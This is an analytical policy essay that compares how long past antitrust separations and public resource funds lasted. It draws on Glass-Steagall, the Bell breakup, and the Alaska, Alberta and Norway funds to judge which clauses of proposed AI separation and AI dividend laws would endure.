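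In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against eight film companies, five of which also owned large cinema chains. Over the next few years the five agreed to sell their cinemas, and court orders known as the Paramount decrees also stopped studios from forcing cinemas to take films in bundles. In the 1980s several studios bought cinemas again, with little resistance from the Justice Department. A judge ended the decrees in August 2020 at the department's request, though some of the rules stayed in force for two more years.

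The decrees never covered Disney, which was small in 1948, or Netflix, which didn't exist. In 2020, still no major Hollywood studio owned any of the three largest American cinema chains, so the split had outlasted the enforcement. By then, however, owning a streaming service was a more useful way for a studio to reach its audience than owning cinemas.

The separation of the Bell telephone system lasted the shortest time. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the settlement that had split the company 12 years earlier. It allowed the seven local companies to offer long-distance service in their own regions once they had opened their networks to competitors. Congress hoped that local and long-distance companies would enter each other's markets, but many merged instead. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, bought two of the other local companies in the 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T, its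 former parent, and took its name. It bought BellSouth a year later. By the end of 2006 the seven local companies had become three.

Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, uses the 1996 act to warn lawmakers now writing AI laws. He writes that people who legislate in the middle of a technological change tend to define the future by what they already know. The act was mostly about telephone calls, even though the internet was about to make them a minor part of the business.

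One part of the Bell separation did last, because AT&T itself came to want it. In 1996 it spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent, partly because rival phone companies disliked buying equipment from a competitor. Ramzanali makes much the same argument for an independent AWS. Patents grew within the first decade after the Bell breakup, so a separation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last.

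### What became of the public funds

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Governor Jay Hammond pushed for a yearly dividend partly so that voters would have a personal reason to protect the fund from politicians. The plan seemed to work. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the earnings on public services, and 83% said no.

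The price of oil collapsed in 2014, leaving Alaska with a large deficit and neither an income tax nor a state sales tax to fill it. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that state law required the full payment. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the state because Alaska's constitution forbids committing revenue to a purpose in advance. The legislature therefore has to approve money for the dividend every year, as it does for other programmes.

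Since 2018 the legislature has withdrawn about 5% of the fund's value each year, but it has never settled how much should go to dividends and how much to the budget. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising to pay the full dividend under the old formula, and he has argued with the legislature about it ever since. The dividend peaked at $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and the state added an energy payment. The old formula would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025, but residents got $1,000. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much.

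Hammond's voters have therefore kept the dividend but not protected its size. They were united in 1999, when the alternative was a vague plan to spend the money. Staying united became much harder once the alternative was closing schools or bringing back an income tax, which would also have hurt some of them.

Alberta also created an oil fund in 1976, the Heritage Savings Trust Fund, which received 30% of the province's revenue from oil, gas and other resources. The government halved that share in 1983 and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after another fall in oil prices. It also began taking the fund's investment income for the budget. The fund was worth about C$12.7 billion in 1987 and roughly C$30 billion in 2025. Consumer prices more than doubled over those 38 years, so the fund's real value was about the same.

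Alberta pays no yearly dividend, and advocates of dividends often cite the contrast with Alaska as proof that voters protect a fund that pays them. The contrast is suggestive, but Alaska's constitution also protected its fund, while Alberta's had only an ordinary law. Two funds are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

Norway limits withdrawals from its oil fund through an agreement that parliament reached in 2001, not through its constitution, and it pays no dividend. The limit was originally 4% of the fund a year on average. Parliament lowered it to 3% in 2017, when it expected lower returns. Governments can spend more in a recession, as they did in 2020. The rule has lasted because the main parties accept it, and because the state's oil revenue goes into the fund first. Any spending then appears in the budget as a withdrawal, which makes an excess easy to see.

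The rule has been easier to keep because the fund's enormous growth has let governments spend more each year. Withdrawals now pay for more than a fifth of the state budget. A long fall in share prices would be a harder test, because keeping to 3% would then mean cutting services or raising taxes.

### What wore them down

| Policy | In force | What ended or weakened it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
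| Glass-Steagall | 1933–1999 | Looser interpretation, then a merger and repeal | Banks still need a separate subsidiary for most securities work |
| Public Utility Holding Company Act | 1935–2005 | Exemptions, then repeal | Simpler utility groups, though many have merged |
| Paramount decrees | 1948–2020 | Weak enforcement, then a court order | The largest cinema chains stayed outside the major studios |
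| Bell separation | 1984–1996 | A new law, then mergers | Equipment makers stayed separate from phone companies |
| Alaska's dividend | Since 1982 | Budget pressure and yearly votes | A large fund and a smaller dividend |
| Alberta's fund | Since 1976 | Budget pressure, which ended regular deposits | A fund worth about the same after inflation |
| Norway's spending rule | Since 2001 | Exceptions in bad years | The rule, with a lower limit |

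The separations usually weakened long before they ended. Regulators made exceptions, companies used them, and the remaining rule then looked outdated. A few companies stood to gain a lot from each exception, while the harm was spread thinly over everyone else. That imbalance would be at least as bad in AI, where one permitted merger could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other public spending was the main threat to the funds. Alaska's dividend came under pressure because the state needed the money for schools and roads, and no oil company had to lobby against it. A national AI dividend would likewise compete with health care, defence and deficit reduction.

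Funds have generally outlasted the separations, but taxes on unusual profits have not. The American oil tax of 1980 lasted only eight years. These are the famous cases, and less famous laws may have different histories. Lasting longer is not always better, because a separation that has solved its problem should probably end. The Securities and Exchange Commission thought the utilities law had reached that point.

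### A settlement and a possible crash

The Live Nation case of 2026 shows how quickly a separation can fail when one politician controls enforcement. Live Nation, a concert promoter, merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010 under rules meant to protect rival venues. The Justice Department later accused the company of breaking those rules, and in 2024 the department and a group of states sued to split it up.

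Bode (2026), in *More Details Emerge On How Trump Cronyism Ruined The Attempt To Break Up Ticketmaster*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on how the case was settled. On 27 February Trump met Live Nation's chief executive, Michael Rapino, to discuss bookings at the Kennedy Center, an arts venue Trump then controlled, and asked why the company hadn't settled. He then told the department to settle, days before the trial. The March deal cost Live Nation $280 million and ended its exclusive booking rights at about 13 amphitheatres, but didn't break up the company. Bode is a fierce critic of the administration, but the account of the meeting comes from people the newspaper interviewed.

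The settlement surprised the states, which continued the case without the department and won in April. As of late August it was unclear whether the court would order a breakup. An AI separation law would therefore be more durable if both the states and the federal government could enforce it. Ramzanali's and Jayapal's plans would both need state enforcement, because they would affect companies whose leaders meet the president regularly.

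A crash would test separation in a different way. Wheeler compares a possible AI bust to the railway bust. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J.P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems. If AI share prices collapsed, a newly independent model developer might run out of money while Google still had its advertising profits. Google would offer to buy it, and regulators would have to choose between breaking the separation rule and letting the developer fail.

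Regulators usually allow the purchase. In the 2008 financial crisis, Bank of America bought the securities firm Merrill Lynch with the government's strong encouragement. Glass-Steagall would have prohibited that if it had still been in force, though Congress could plausibly have suspended the law for the emergency.

Past busts left useful infrastructure behind, such as cheap railways and internet cables. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust might spread fewer benefits, because the big cloud companies could charge for access to the infrastructure more effectively than earlier owners could. Open-weight models might be an exception, since anyone can keep using them after their developer fails.

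A fund would lose value in a crash, but it would still hold its shares. The greater danger is that the government would try to rescue the companies. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse rescues. The ban on rescues in Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, covers only the fund's own money. Congress could use other money, and it would have more reason to do so if the public owned half of a company.

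### Which clauses would last

The weakest part of S. 4825 is its dependence on yearly appropriations. A court ruling made Alaska's dividend depend on a yearly vote, but the bill's dividend would depend on one from the start. Social Security is a better model because its benefits are paid automatically unless Congress changes the law. Congress could set up the AI dividend the same way, since the federal constitution has no equivalent of Alaska's ban on committing revenue in advance.

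The fund probably couldn't pay $1,000 a person for some years, so few voters would depend on it when it was most vulnerable. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans supported the 50% transfer in a June 2026 survey, but supporting a proposal in a survey takes little effort. A small dividend that began immediately might protect the fund better than a promise of a large one, but it would have to be large enough to notice. Hardly anyone would campaign to keep the $6 or so a year that a 5% stake in OpenAI might pay.

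The shares themselves would be harder to take away. A later Congress could cut a tax rate in one line of a budget bill, but it would have to sell the fund's shares or hand them back to the companies. A sale is more likely. Britain began selling its telephone company, BT, to private investors in 1984 and used the money in its general budget. S. 4825 lets the commission sell AI shares, and only an ordinary law would stop a future government from spending the proceeds. Alaska's constitution gives its fund's principal much stronger protection, but adding similar protection to the U.S. Constitution would need the support of three-quarters of the states.

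Some clauses in Ramzanali's cloud bill are as open to interpretation as the word "principally" was. A friendly regulator could decide that an investor with 24% has no ability to affect strategic decisions. The bill's 25% threshold would be much harder to reinterpret. But fixed numbers become outdated, and the Treasury could use its yearly adjustments to raise S. 4825's computing threshold until almost every model was exempt.

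The ten-year charter renewals in Jayapal's framework would give lobbyists a regular opportunity to weaken the terms. They would also give the government regular leverage over the companies, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model frequent leverage makes a promise believable. Ten years is a long time in AI, so a shorter period would probably be better for the largest developers.

The Windfall Clause has the opposite problem, because a company would owe the most when it was richest and hardest to compel. Its designers hoped that small early payments might build a habit, but OpenAI dropped its profit cap before any habit had formed. A company could make its promise more credible by giving shares to an independent charity now.

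Some of the people who would pay for redistribution are already proposing it. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei told billionaires that if they didn't support a good tax on AI wealth, they would get a "bad version designed by a mob". Like Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, his relies on the rich conceding while they still fear something worse. If companies are offering to share because of that fear, governments should ask for shares and binding laws now, before it fades.
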